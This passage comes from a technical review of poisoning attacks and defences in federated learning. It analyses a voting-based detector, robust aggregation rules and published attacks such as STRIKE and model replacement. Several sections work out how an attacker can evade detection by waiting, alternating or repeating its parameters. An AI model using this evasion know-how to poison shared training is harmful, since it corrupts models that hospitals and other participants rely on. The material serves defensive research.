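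Shalom and colleagues used the length of a change, which avoids the cancellation that occurs in an average. This difference does not fully explain why their test got worse with more parameters. If the target were equally far away in every parameter and the attacker's noise had faded, the honest changes would get longer with each added parameter while the attacker's stayed close to zero, so detection would become easier. Detection becomes harder if the total distance to the target stays the same as parameters are added and the attacker's messages vary as randomly as the honest ones. Shalom and colleagues do not report the distance to the target in each case, so the cause remains uncertain.

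The second situation is more realistic for neural networks. *Secure-CHG* (2026) describes it for late training, when the expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ², where σ² is the variance of each parameter. If an attacker keeps its update about as long as an honest one, that update is about as far from the honest updates as they are from one another. But it can still include a very large change in one output bias, as in the earlier example of a blended message.

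The table below compares three ways of reducing an update to one number. The figures come from a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every parameter, and that the attacker's update has the same variation plus a shift of 10 in one output bias.

| Parameters compared | Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Shift in the length, in standard deviations | Typical largest entry of an honest update (attacker: about 10) |
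|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 5.0 |

At 1.2 million parameters, about the size of the network in the digit experiments, only the largest entry still reveals the attacker. It would not reveal an attacker that spread its change over the whole network, as might happen with a false model trained from scratch. A shift of 0.009 in each parameter has the same total length of 10 but does not affect the largest entry.

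*A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) proves that tests based on sums of squares work well when a difference is spread over many values, and that tests based on the maximum work better when it is concentrated in a few. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) derives conditions under which each kind of test is no better than raising alarms at random, and combines the two into a test that works in both situations. Because the attacker chooses the false model, a coordinating node has good reason to run both kinds of test.

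Random projection, which replaces the parameters with a smaller set of random combinations of them, does not solve the problem. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) shows that it nearly preserves the distances between updates and greatly reduces the computation that distance-based rules need. But distances that did not reveal the attacker before projection will not reveal it afterward. Testing each layer separately, and the output biases on their own, makes more sense. A shift of 10 in one of ten biases is obvious by any measure except the plain average, where changes to the other biases can cancel it.

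Averaging over many rounds also makes an attacker easier to detect, but the gain depends on the order of the calculation. If ordinary variation is independent from round to round and the attacker's shift persists, averaging each agent's updates over 100 rounds and then taking the length raises the signal at 1.2 million parameters from 0.06 to about 6.4 standard deviations. Shalom and colleagues' formula takes the length in each round and then averages the lengths, which raises the signal only to about 0.6. Lasting differences between honest agents limit the gain from either method.

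The node can also avoid the question of dimension by testing how an agent's model behaves. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) describes peer networks in which each agent tests an incoming model on its own data, and *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) argues that active probing reveals faults that a comparison of parameters misses. To check for a constant-output attack, the node can run the model on a varied set of unlabelled inputs and count the predictions for each class. With ten classes, it has only ten numbers to compare, however many parameters the model has. But a heavily blended message may still give normal predictions, so the count works best alongside a test of the parameters.

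### Requirements and weaknesses

All the tests in the table except the own-gradient test need access to individual messages, which secure aggregation hides.

| Test | What it needs | What it reveals | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last values | Many complete runs; honest agents that start from similar values | Which neighbour is a stubborn attacker | An honest first message; changes that cancel across parameters |
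| Gap added up over a run | Messages from every round, over several runs | That there is an attack, even some distance away; less reliably, who is behind it | Label skew; many attackers nearby. Its performance against blended attacks is unknown |
| Own gradient | Labelled data similar to the other agents'; many runs or many examples | That there is an attack, but not who is behind it | A target that suits the agent's own data; label skew; a check made before the model drifts |
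| Neighbours' changes | A settled model; an honest majority; similar data; one run | Which neighbour is the attacker | Imitated changes; honest gradients close to zero; a large change in a few of very many parameters |

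## Running the federated detector

Shalom and colleagues' federated detector adapts their test of neighbours' changes so that a coordinating node can run it during training. The node compares all the agents, keeps a record of votes for each one and leaves out those with a bad record. Like the original test, the detector does not work with secure aggregation.

### The procedure

Before training, the node chooses an interval length ΔT, which was five rounds in the experiments, and a threshold constant δᵤ. As Shalom and colleagues describe it, the node then follows these steps:

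1. In round t, compute each agent's change since its last upload, ΔWⱼ(t) = Wⱼ(t) − Wⱼ(t − 1).
2. For agent j, compute the coordinatewise median of the other agents' changes.
3. Subtract this median from agent j's change and take the largest absolute entry. The result is the agent's score for the round, Uⱼ(t).
4. At the end of the interval, average the agent's ΔT scores.
5. Flag the agent for that interval if the average exceeds δᵤ√N.
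6. Treat each interval as one vote. If the agent has been flagged in more than half of all intervals so far, leave its parameters out of the average during the next interval.
7. Keep scoring excluded agents, and readmit an agent once its flagged intervals make up less than half of the total.

An excluded agent therefore has to keep training and sending parameters. The rule does not cover an agent flagged in exactly half of its intervals. The simplest choice is to leave that agent's status unchanged.

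The table shows one round of a made-up example with five agents and three parameters. Agent 5 is malicious, and the third parameter is the output bias for its target class.

| Agent | Change since last upload | Median of the others' changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, −0.1, 0.0) | (0.15, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.1, 0.05) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.15, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 |
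| 4 | (0.2, 0.0, 0.1) | (0.15, −0.1, 0.05) | 0.10 |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.1, 1.5) | (0.2, −0.1, 0.05) | 1.45 |

Suppose agent 5 scores 1.45, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.85 over five rounds, an average of 1.1, while no honest agent averages more than 0.2. With δᵤ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45, so the node flags only agent 5. If the node flags agent 5 in three of its first four intervals, it excludes the agent. After three clean intervals in a row, agent 5's record would be three flags in seven, and the node would readmit it.

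The factor √N makes the threshold more lenient in larger federations. With δᵤ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.45 for 5 agents, 0.89 for 20 and 2.0 for 100. Adding agents does not by itself make honest agents' changes more scattered, so an operator who enlarges the federation should lower δᵤ to compensate.

### What voting adds

The detector can be unreliable in a single interval and still be useful over several. Suppose the node flags an honest agent in 20% of intervals and a malicious one in 70%. If the intervals are independent, the chance of a flag in at least three out of five intervals is about 6% for the honest agent and 84% for the malicious one. With 21 intervals, the chance of a flag in a majority of them is about 0.1% for the honest agent and 97% for the malicious one.

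The record is much less reliable at the start. After one interval, the vote is the same as the single flag, so the node would exclude about four of the 19 honest agents. After five intervals, it would exclude about one.

How much voting reduces false alarms depends heavily on whether an agent's errors are independent across intervals. Suppose one in five honest agents has unusual data that trigger a flag in every interval, and the others are never flagged. The average false-alarm probability is again 20%, but voting does not reduce it, because the same agents lose every vote. Voting corrects temporary errors, such as those from random batches of examples, but not errors caused by lasting differences in data. An honest hospital that treats only one disease could therefore stay excluded for the whole of training.

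### The two lemmas

The guarantee has two parts. The first lemma states that, for a single interval, some values of δᵤ and ΔT give a false-alarm probability below 1/2 and a detection probability above 1/2. It assumes that most agents are honest and that the data are i.i.d. and *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under some normal distribution.

The second lemma is about the votes. If those two inequalities hold in every interval, then with probability 1 there is a point in training after which the node ignores every malicious agent and includes every honest one. The lemma does not specify when that point occurs.

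To prove the second lemma, Shalom and colleagues compare the number of wrong votes with the number of heads from a coin that lands heads with probability p < 1/2. The chance that at least half of K tosses are heads is at most [4p(1 − p)]^(K/2), which shrinks exponentially as K grows. The sum of these chances over all K is therefore finite, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that only finitely many majorities are wrong. Since there are finitely many agents, the errors eventually stop.

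The same bound can be used to estimate how many intervals the detector would get wrong. With a 20% false-alarm probability, the bound is 0.8^K, which sums to 4 over all K. An honest agent would therefore be wrongly excluded for at most four intervals on average, however long training lasts. With a 70% detection probability, a malicious agent would contribute during at most about 11 intervals on average, plus the first one, when there are no votes yet.

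The proof does not fully justify the coin comparison. Shalom and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the intervals do not overlap, but the intervals can still depend on each other because the agents keep the same data throughout and each interval starts from the model that the last one produced. It would be enough if the chance of an error stayed below p regardless of what happened in earlier intervals, but the first lemma does not show this.

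### The bounds behind the first lemma

The longer manuscript by Shalom and colleagues gives explicit bounds for one interval. Write v_H for the spread of the honest agents' changes (a variance), v_A for that of the noise the attacker adds, and μ for the average honest change in the parameter where the attacker differs most. The attacker in this proof sends a fixed false model plus noise. The bounds are

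- false-alarm probability ≤ 2 exp(−δᵤ²N / (2v_H)),
- probability of missing the attacker ≤ exp(−max{0, μ − δᵤ√N}² / (2(v_H + v_A))).

As training converges, v_H shrinks to zero, so the first bound does too. According to the manuscript, the second bound also goes to zero.

The false-alarm bound is too low for a neural network because it is the standard bound for one random number, while the score is the largest of many. A simple correction multiplies the bound by the number of parameters. For a false-alarm probability of 1% in one round, the uncorrected formula puts the threshold at about 3.3 standard deviations, while the corrected one puts it at about 6.2 for a network with 1.2 million parameters. The largest entry of an honest update in such a network is typically about 5 standard deviations, so the lower threshold would flag practically every honest agent. With the correction, the false-alarm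 probability still goes to zero if v_H does, but later.

The detection bound has a more serious problem. The manuscript gives the average honest change as

μ = (nₐ/N)(M − W) − αE[∇F],

where nₐ is the number of attackers, M the false model, W the honest agents' parameters, α the step size and E[∇F] the average gradient. The first term is the pull of the attackers and the second is the correction from honest training. Shalom and colleagues state that μ is not zero. But once an attacked model settles at a fixed step size, the pull and the correction cancel, and μ is zero. If the step size vanishes instead, W approaches M and both terms go to zero. In either case μ eventually falls below δᵤ√N, the bound on the miss probability becomes 1, and nothing guarantees detection.

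The second lemma requires a detection probability above 1/2 in every interval, so it stops applying at the same point. Both lemmas may still describe early training well, when the honest agents' models are changing a lot.

### Results with the detector on

Shalom and colleagues report that in the digit experiments, the model recovered and converged to the honest model after the coordinating node detected and isolated the attackers. In the heart-recording experiment, the node caught the attack early, and training converged as if there had been no attack. In the traffic-light experiment, the detector also kept the constant-output attack from taking over the model. In the related label-flipping test, the model classified "go" pictures correctly again.

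Shalom and colleagues also present the digit experiment with label skew as evidence that the detector works when agents have different digits. The lemmas don't cover this case because they assume i.i.d. data.

These results are all error rates of the global model, which Shalom and colleagues chose as their main measure over the detection probabilities for individual agents. The error rate matters most to users, but it can hide false alarms. In the label-skew experiment, every digit belonged to exactly two honest agents, so if the node had wrongly excluded one of them, the others would still have covered all ten digits and the error rate might hardly have changed. In the i.i.d. experiment with 20 agents, losing one honest agent removes only 5% of the training images. A false alarm would do far more harm in a federation where only one hospital has examples of a rare disease.

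For the label-skew experiment, the manuscript plots detection probability against false-alarm probability with 3, 5 and 10 honest agents and one attacker. Detection was harder when the attacker made up a larger share of the federation, so the detector is least reliable in small federations, where one agent can do the most damage. One likely reason is that the median of a few changes is a less stable baseline, and the attacker's own change affects the baseline for the honest agents.

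The timing of the attack also made it easier to detect in the experiments, because the attacker made its largest changes when it had no clean votes to protect it. With the mixing weight used there, the false model's share of the attacker's message rises from 0 to 59% in the first five rounds. It rises by another 11 percentage points in the next five, and by only about 0.3 points in rounds 96 to 100.

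As of December 2026, neither a finished extended version of the conference paper nor a replication by another group appears to be public. The conference paper promised an extended version with detailed proofs, and the 2024 slides by Shalom and colleagues describe the proofs as already presented there. A longer manuscript with the same title, in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, contains proofs but still promises an extended version and has an appendix marked "TODO". *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) cites the paper, but that alone is not independent evidence that the method works.

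### An attacker that waits

Taking a majority of all votes gives an agent credit for past good behaviour. If an attacker keeps g(t) at 1 for the first 100 rounds and each interval lasts five rounds, it collects 20 clean votes. Even if the node flags every interval after that, the flags reach a majority only after 21 intervals, or 105 rounds. In general, the attacker can attack for about as many rounds as it behaved honestly.

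In the one-parameter estimate with 20 agents and r = 0.9, the model reaches its resting point, 34% of the way to the false model, in fewer than 105 rounds. With r = 0.99, it also reaches its resting point in that time, but at 84% of the way. A delayed attack can therefore have its full effect before the vote goes against the attacker, which never happens if training ends within those 105 rounds.

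Imperfect detection usually makes the wait longer. With the earlier flag probabilities of 20% without an attack and 70% during one, false alarms would produce about four flags in the first 20 intervals, but the vote would still typically take about 30 intervals of attack, or 150 rounds, to change.

An attacker that knows the schedule can avoid exclusion. It behaves honestly in the first interval, attacks in the second, and keeps alternating, so its flags never exceed half of the votes. Switching back to honest parameters also causes a large change, so the attacker must make both switches within the same interval, for example by sending the false model in the first four rounds and honest parameters in the fifth. With 20 agents and r = 0.9, the model would then swing between about 12% and 22% of the way to the false model until training ends.

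In describing the detector, Shalom and colleagues also write that when the coordinating node suspects an agent, it "ignores its parameter updates for the next ∆T updates." This suggests a quicker response, in which a single flagged interval is enough to suspend an agent. The formal rule and the second lemma instead use the majority of all votes, and it is not clear how to reconcile the two.

The table compares both readings with a third option, a majority of only the last five intervals. The percentages again assume independent intervals with probabilities of 20% and 70%. The last column assumes that the attacker behaved for 100 rounds and was not flagged, but is then flagged in every interval.

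| Rule | Honest agent excluded | Malicious agent excluded | Rounds of attack before exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend after one flagged interval | 20% | 70% | 5 |
| Majority of the last five intervals | 6% | 84% | 15 |
| Majority of all intervals | Falls towards 0% | Rises towards 100% if it attacks throughout | 105 |

Suspending an agent immediately limits the damage from a late attack but constantly removes honest agents. Suspending an agent only when the detector has flagged it in most of the last five decisions is a reasonable compromise, although the error rates never fall to zero.

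Another solution is a running total that cannot go below zero. *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023) uses one called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The total rises when an agent looks suspicious and falls when it does not, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Because the total stops at zero, a long clean history cannot offset later suspicious behavior.

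A simple version for the federated detector would add 1 for a flagged interval, subtract 1 for a clean one, and exclude the agent when the total reaches 3. With a 70% detection probability, it would exclude a malicious agent after about six intervals of attack on average, even if the agent had previously behaved for 1,000 rounds. With a 20% false-alarm probability, it would exclude an honest agent after 135 intervals on average. A group of 19 honest agents would still have one wrongful exclusion about every seven intervals, so the operator may prefer a higher limit or a way to readmit agents quickly. A milder penalty would also reduce the harm from mistakes. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) gives suspicious agents a reduced weight for several rounds.

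All these waiting times assume that agents take part in every round. If the node picks a random tenth of the agents each round, five uploads from one agent take about 50 rounds, and 21 intervals take more than 1,000. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) includes a theorem on how detection over time fails when agents take part only occasionally. The detector's first step also needs a new definition in that case, because the change since an agent's last upload would include everything the global model learned in the rounds between.

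### An attacker that repeats its parameters

The detector measures how an agent's parameters change, so an attacker can try keeping its parameters fixed. If it sends identical parameters every time, its change is zero, and its score is the largest entry of the honest agents' median change. This score is high while the honest agents' parameters all move in the same direction and falls towards zero as they settle.

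A blended attack ends up in the same position. If H(t) is what a typical honest agent sends and M is the false model, the attacker's change differs from an honest one by

[g(t − 1) − g(t)] (M − H(t − 1)) − [1 − g(t)] (H(t) − H(t − 1)).

The first term is the newly added part of the false model. It is small if the attacker changes g(t) slowly. The second term is the part of the honest movement that the attacker does not follow, and it vanishes when the honest agents stop moving.

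Suppose an attacker in the one-parameter estimate, with 20 agents and r = 0.9, switches from sending honest parameters to sending the pure false model every round. The attacker's score is 1 in the round of the switch, 0.045 in the next round, and about 15% lower in each round after that. The averages for the first two five-round intervals are 0.23 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.1 would flag only the switch, although the model keeps drifting towards its resting point afterwards.

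The 2019 test by Shalom and colleagues compares the lengths of the changes divided by the step size. It detects repetition much better, since it can catch an agent that moves less than the others as well as one that moves more. The table shows the results of both versions on the earlier toy case, with agent 5 now repeating its parameters and a step size of 0.01.

| Agent | Score in the federated version | Difference in length in the 2019 version |
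|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | +10.8 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −1.1 |
| 5 (repeats its parameters) | 0.20 | −23.4 |

Agent 5's federated score is less than half the threshold of 0.45. In the 2019 version, agent 5's difference is more than twice that of any honest agent.

Dividing by the step size keeps the comparison stable over time. If a smaller step size makes all the honest changes ten times smaller, agent 5's federated score falls from 0.20 to 0.02 while the threshold stays the same. In the 2019 version, the difference remains −23.4. The division no longer helps once the federation has settled and the honest changes almost disappear.

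In a large network, the repeating attacker can look like the most normal participant. Suppose 19 honest agents have settled and their changes are random, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1.2 million parameters. An honest agent's score is then about 5, but the attacker's is only about 1.4, because the median of 19 random changes varies much less than a single agent's change. A test that flags only high scores will never flag this attacker.

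*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) acknowledges the same weakness in a filter that compares an agent's latest model with its earlier ones. The filter misses well-designed attacks that vary little between rounds, so it is not meant to be the only defence. It also skips the first rounds, when honest models change so abruptly that they could look like attacks.

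A separate check can easily catch exact repetition. *BF-Meta* (2024), a design that combines federated learning with a blockchain, blacklists agents that upload repeated parameters. Honest training on random batches almost never produces identical parameters twice, so this check should cause few false alarms. But an attacker can evade it by adding a little noise, as the attacker in Shalom and colleagues' proof does.

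A more robust fix is to measure each agent's change from the global model, as suggested earlier for settled federations. In the one-parameter estimate, the repeating attacker's score then stays at about 0.69 after the model has settled, while the honest agents' scores are close to zero. Only the first step of the procedure has to change. No published test covers this version, so an operator should try it on simulated attacks first.

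### Setting the threshold without known attackers

The first lemma proves that a suitable δᵤ exists but gives no way to find it, and the manuscript does not report the value used in the experiments. Operators usually have no recorded attacks on their own models to learn a threshold from.

Setting the false-alarm rate requires only runs without attackers. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) does this for a different score by collecting scores from such runs during development, choosing a high quantile as the threshold and keeping it fixed. For the federated detector, the 80% quantile of the interval averages would give a false-alarm probability of about 20%, which voting can reduce. Scores usually fall as training settles, so the operator should set separate thresholds for early, middle and late rounds. The runs must also reflect the real differences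 between the agents' data, since a threshold from i.i.d. test data would be too strict for hospitals with different patients.

Without clean runs, the node can derive the threshold from the current scores. *FedNIA* (2025) uses the mean plus λ standard deviations, with a default of λ = 2 because λ = 1 caused many false alarms and λ = 3 missed substantially more attackers. This formula can fail in a small federation, because an attacker's own score raises both the mean and the standard deviation. With five agents, no score can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a lone attacker would always pass at λ = 2.

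*TinyGuard* (2026) uses a safer threshold, the median plus a multiple of the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. A minority of attackers can't move either number far. But with few agents the deviation can be zero, as it is for the five scores in the first toy table (0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 1.45). The threshold would then be 0.10, and the node would flag honest agent 3 along with the attacker. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* uses the standard deviation when this happens, which brings back the problem with five agents. Setting a fixed minimum for the median absolute deviation avoids both problems.

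Thresholds that depend only on the current scores can also flag honest agents, because some agent always has the highest score even when there is no attack. According to *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), a method that keeps refining its threshold could flag nearly half of the remaining agents when there are no attackers. The paper's method therefore also requires a minimum difference between agents before it flags anyone. The federated detector could likewise require a score to exceed both the relative threshold and a fixed minimum.

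*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* uses only the order of the scores, not their scale. If all agents have the same kind of data and none is malicious, every ranking of the agents is equally likely in each round. The operator can simulate random rankings before training starts and choose the alarm limit that gives the desired average time between false alarms. Setting the limit this way requires no attacks or clean runs, but the method depends even more than the others on agents having similar data. An honest agent with unusual data would rank near the top round after round, so its total would climb like an attacker's.

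None of these methods measures the detection probability, which depends on what the attacker sends. To estimate it, the operator can run tests in which it has one agent send a blended false model, starting early in some runs and late in others. In a third set of runs, the agent repeats its parameters. The majority vote works only if the detector flags more than half of the intervals in each case. If it does so only when the attack starts early, it has passed the test that Shalom and colleagues gave it but would still miss an attacker that waits.

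## Combining updates so that one agent counts for less

A coordinating node can also limit an attack without finding the attacker. Instead of averaging the agents' updates, it combines them with a *robust aggregation rule*, which keeps a minority of agents from moving the result far, whatever they send. Most of these rules use only the current round's updates, so an attacker gains nothing from a long honest record. But they also discard or shrink honest updates, which does the most harm when the agents' data differ.

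### The rules on one example

Suppose four honest agents change the output bias for the target class by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in one round, and an attacker changes it by 50. The honest agents' average change is 1.05, but the average of all five is 10.84. In the following rules, f is the number of attackers the operator wants to withstand.

- The coordinatewise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. With an even number of agents, it averages the two middle values.
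- The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It adds up each update's squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total.
- *Multi-Krum* averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) uses N − f of them.
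- *Norm clipping* scales down every update that is longer than a fixed limit and then averages them all.

The table shows the results for f = 1 and a clipping limit of 2. In the last column, the attacker stays within the honest range and sends 1.2.

| Rule | Attacker sends 50 | Attacker sends 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.84 | 1.08 |
| Coordinatewise median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.10 | 1.10 |
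| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 1.20 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Norm clipping | 1.24 | 1.08 |

With the median or the trimmed mean, an attacker achieves no more by sending 50 than by sending 1.2. Krum does worse when the attacker sends 1.2, because the two agents that send 1.2 are each other's nearest neighbours and Krum returns their value.

### What an attacker can still do

A small shift matters if it recurs in every round. The following unpublished calculation estimates its effect under the median, assuming that the honest values of a parameter are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that one attacker always sends a very high value. The parameter's displacement settles at the shift per round divided by 1 − r, where r is again the fraction of a displacement that remains after one round of honest training.

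| Agents | Shift of the median per round | Resting point, r = 0.9 | Resting point, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30σ | 3.0σ | 30σ |
| 20 | 0.065σ | 0.65σ | 6.5σ |
| 100 | 0.013σ | 0.13σ | 1.3σ |

With the median, the damage depends on how much the honest agents disagree, not on the attacker's false model. If their data are similar, a constant output is very hard to maintain. In the earlier digit example, honest training reduces the lead of an always-9 model by up to 2.4 per round. Agents with balanced data make nearly the same correction, so the median of their values and the attacker's is close to that correction too. The attacker could try to preserve the constant output through other parameters, but the median limits its influence there too.

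Like the tests based on length, Krum and norm clipping measure whole updates, so a big change in one bias hardly affects the result in a large network. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) also suggests comparing updates layer by layer.

### Local filtering in peer networks

Without a coordinating node, each agent has to apply a rule to what its neighbours send. In the *local filtering* method of Sundaram and Gharesifard, an honest agent does the following in each round:

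1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. From the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.
4. It takes a training step that lowers its own loss.

With F = 1, an agent whose value is 1.1 and whose neighbours send 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 50 discards 0.9 and 50. An agent that receives the same values but whose own value is 0.9 discards only 50, because no neighbour sent a lower value than its own. If an agent has at most F malicious neighbours, any malicious value that survives the filter lies between two honest values.

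The network needs enough connections for the agents to agree even though they discard some of the values they receive. Suppose that each honest agent has at most F malicious neighbours, which may send different values to different agents. The connections are sufficient if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Otherwise, two groups could each filter out everything the other sends and never agree. Five fully connected agents meet the condition for F = 1, since the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group.

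If there are at most F attackers in the whole network and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, a less demanding condition is necessary and sufficient. The condition is that, for any two separate groups of agents, either every agent in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 agents across both groups do.

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the honest agents then end up between the lowest and the highest of their individual optima. The proof assumes a single parameter, convex losses with bounded slopes, and step sizes that go to zero but have an infinite sum. The filter removes any value above the highest honest one. If an honest agent's value is above the highest honest optimum, training pushes it down. The same argument works at the lower end.

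That range has no upper end if one honest agent has only nines, because that agent's loss keeps falling as the bias for 9 rises. The guarantee therefore does not exclude a constant output. The agents also may not settle. In one example, three honest agents prefer the value 0, a fourth prefers 9, and a fifth is malicious. When the malicious agent copies the majority, the three filter out the fourth agent's value and everyone moves towards 0. When it sends a value above the fourth agent's, the three filter out the malicious value instead and move up again. By alternating between the two, the malicious agent keeps the network oscillating forever.

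A method that resists attackers must lose some accuracy, because any method that always finds the joint optimum when everyone is honest can be steered by an undetected attacker. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example of how large the loss can be. Three quarters of the agents form a fully connected core, and each remaining agent is connected to three core agents of its own, so no core agent has more than one outer neighbour. If the core agents prefer 0 and the outer agents prefer b, the joint optimum is b/4. But even with F = 1, which allows each core agent one malicious neighbour, all the outer agents could be attackers. A method that guarantees a result within the range of honest agents' preferences must therefore return 0, so the outer agents, a quarter of the network, have no influence even when they are honest.

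### When honest updates look like outliers

Label skew makes honest values more spread out, which gives the attacker more influence. Suppose that the global model already predicts 9 for every image. Two honest agents have only nines, so they leave the bias for 9 almost unchanged. Two others have no nines and lower it by 2.4. If the attacker sends any positive change, the median is about 0 and the model keeps predicting 9. The average of the four honest changes would be −1.2. The trimmed mean still lowers the bias by 0.8, because it includes one of the two −2.4 values.

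The median can also do harm without an attacker. If ten agents each have examples of a different digit, then for each digit, one agent raises the score and the other nine lower it. The median lies among the nine agents' values, so the network hardly learns from the only agent that has examples of that digit. A hospital that alone treats a rare disease is in the same position. If three out of five hospitals have only normal heartbeats, the median for every parameter lies within the range of those three hospitals' values, so training can produce a model that always predicts "normal" even though every hospital is honest.

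Distance-based rules have a similar problem. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that Krum's guarantees assume honest updates lie close together, which is not true under label skew. It also notes that if the honest updates form several clusters, the *geometric median* (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) can be a compromise that matches no agent's training.

If attackers can only falsify labels, strong label skew can be a reason to keep the plain average. Peng, Li and colleagues prove that the average's error is then within a constant factor of the lowest error that any rule can guarantee.

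### An attack designed for skewed data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that under label skew, many honest updates cluster at some distance from the average of all honest updates. Their attack, STRIKE, hides malicious updates in this cluster. A rule that favors the densest group then accepts the malicious updates and treats the remaining honest ones as outliers.

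They tested the attack with 20% malicious agents. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-12 (a subset of the ImageNet photographs), they divided each class unevenly among 50 agents. FEMNIST is naturally skewed because each of its 3,597 agents has one person's handwriting. The table gives the accuracy under the most harmful of six older attacks, then under STRIKE. The DnC rule removes updates that stand out along the main direction in which the updates vary.

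| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinatewise median | 49.2% → 48.3% | 51.4% → 43.0% | 58.4% → 55.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 47.6% → 42.9% | 52.7% → 27.2% | 62.1% → 22.1% |
| Geometric median | 53.6% → 52.9% | 59.7% → 43.3% | 66.2% → 39.4% |
| DnC | 60.8% → 59.2% | 59.8% → 53.4% | 75.4% → 17.6% |

DnC looked like the safest of these rules on FEMNIST until Liu and colleagues tried an attack that took skew into account. The median had the lowest accuracy under the older attacks but lost the least accuracy under the new one. Good results against known attacks therefore do not predict how well a rule will do against an attacker that adapts to it.

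Liu and colleagues also tried to correct for skewed data by averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule. On ImageNet-12, this did not improve accuracy under STRIKE, which was still only 39% to 40% with the median, the geometric median or DnC.

STRIKE lowers accuracy in general and has no target class. Its attacker also sees every honest update, which an ordinary participant does not. STRIKE's advantage over older attacks shrank as the agents' data became more similar.

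### Recent comparisons

Kirilenko and colleagues compared rules for combining updates on CIFAR-10 with moderate label skew. Four of the 20 agents were malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. Without an attack, plain averaging was 84.5% accurate. The sign-flipping attack reverses the direction of the malicious updates, and the ALIE attack shifts them slightly within the normal variation. In the model-replacement attack, the malicious agents send scaled-up updates to install a backdoor.

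| Rule | Accuracy, sign flipping | Accuracy, ALIE | Accuracy, label flipping | Accuracy, model replacement | Backdoor success, model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinatewise median | 78.4% | 54.0% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 94.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.9% | 70.6% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Geometric median | 81.8% | 68.5% | 80.9% | 83.8% | 92.4% |
| Krum | 46.6% | 27.6% | 70.2% | 51.6% | 6.5% |
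| Multi-Krum | 83.9% | 65.5% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 1.5% |
| Zeno | 83.4% | 83.7% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 1.9% |

Zeno did best overall, but it needs labelled examples at the coordinating node, here ten per class. Among the other rules, Multi-Krum resisted every attack except ALIE. Krum's results were identical under model replacement and another backdoor attack, so it probably never chose a malicious update in either. If so, the drop from 84.5% to 51.6% came from using only one agent's update per round.

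The median could still resist a constant-output attack, even though it failed against the backdoor. A constant output misclassifies honest agents' own examples, so their training corrects it. Their training hardly corrects a backdoor because they have no images with the trigger, and small shifts can add up. *LiBRA* (2026) also found that neither the median nor the trimmed mean resisted a pixel-trigger backdoor in any configuration.

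In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) tested label flipping from one source class to one target class. The 50 agents held different mixes of classes, and half of them took part in each round. When 25% of the agents were malicious, models trained with Krum, the trimmed mean or the median still recognised about 85% to 87% of the source class on handwritten digits. On CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, they recognised at most 2.4%, although the overall F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) stayed near 0.7.

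Skew may explain the difference, because if few honest agents hold the source class, the attackers can outnumber them on that class while remaining a minority overall. But the results on network traffic were erratic. In most runs, the models recognised the source class less well with 5% malicious agents than with 10%, so these results do not establish a safe share of attackers.

When García-Márquez and colleagues had just one agent randomise its labels, the trimmed mean lost considerable accuracy on CIFAR-10 but held up on two other image datasets. Krum resisted the attack but slightly reduced accuracy. In *FedGreed* (2025), five of ten agents flipped labels on MNIST, and accuracy fell substantially under the plain average, the median and the trimmed mean.

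None of these comparisons included a constant-output attack. The closest evidence about a robust rule is still that PoisonedFL succeeded against the trimmed mean, although that attack had no target class.

### Voting between separate models

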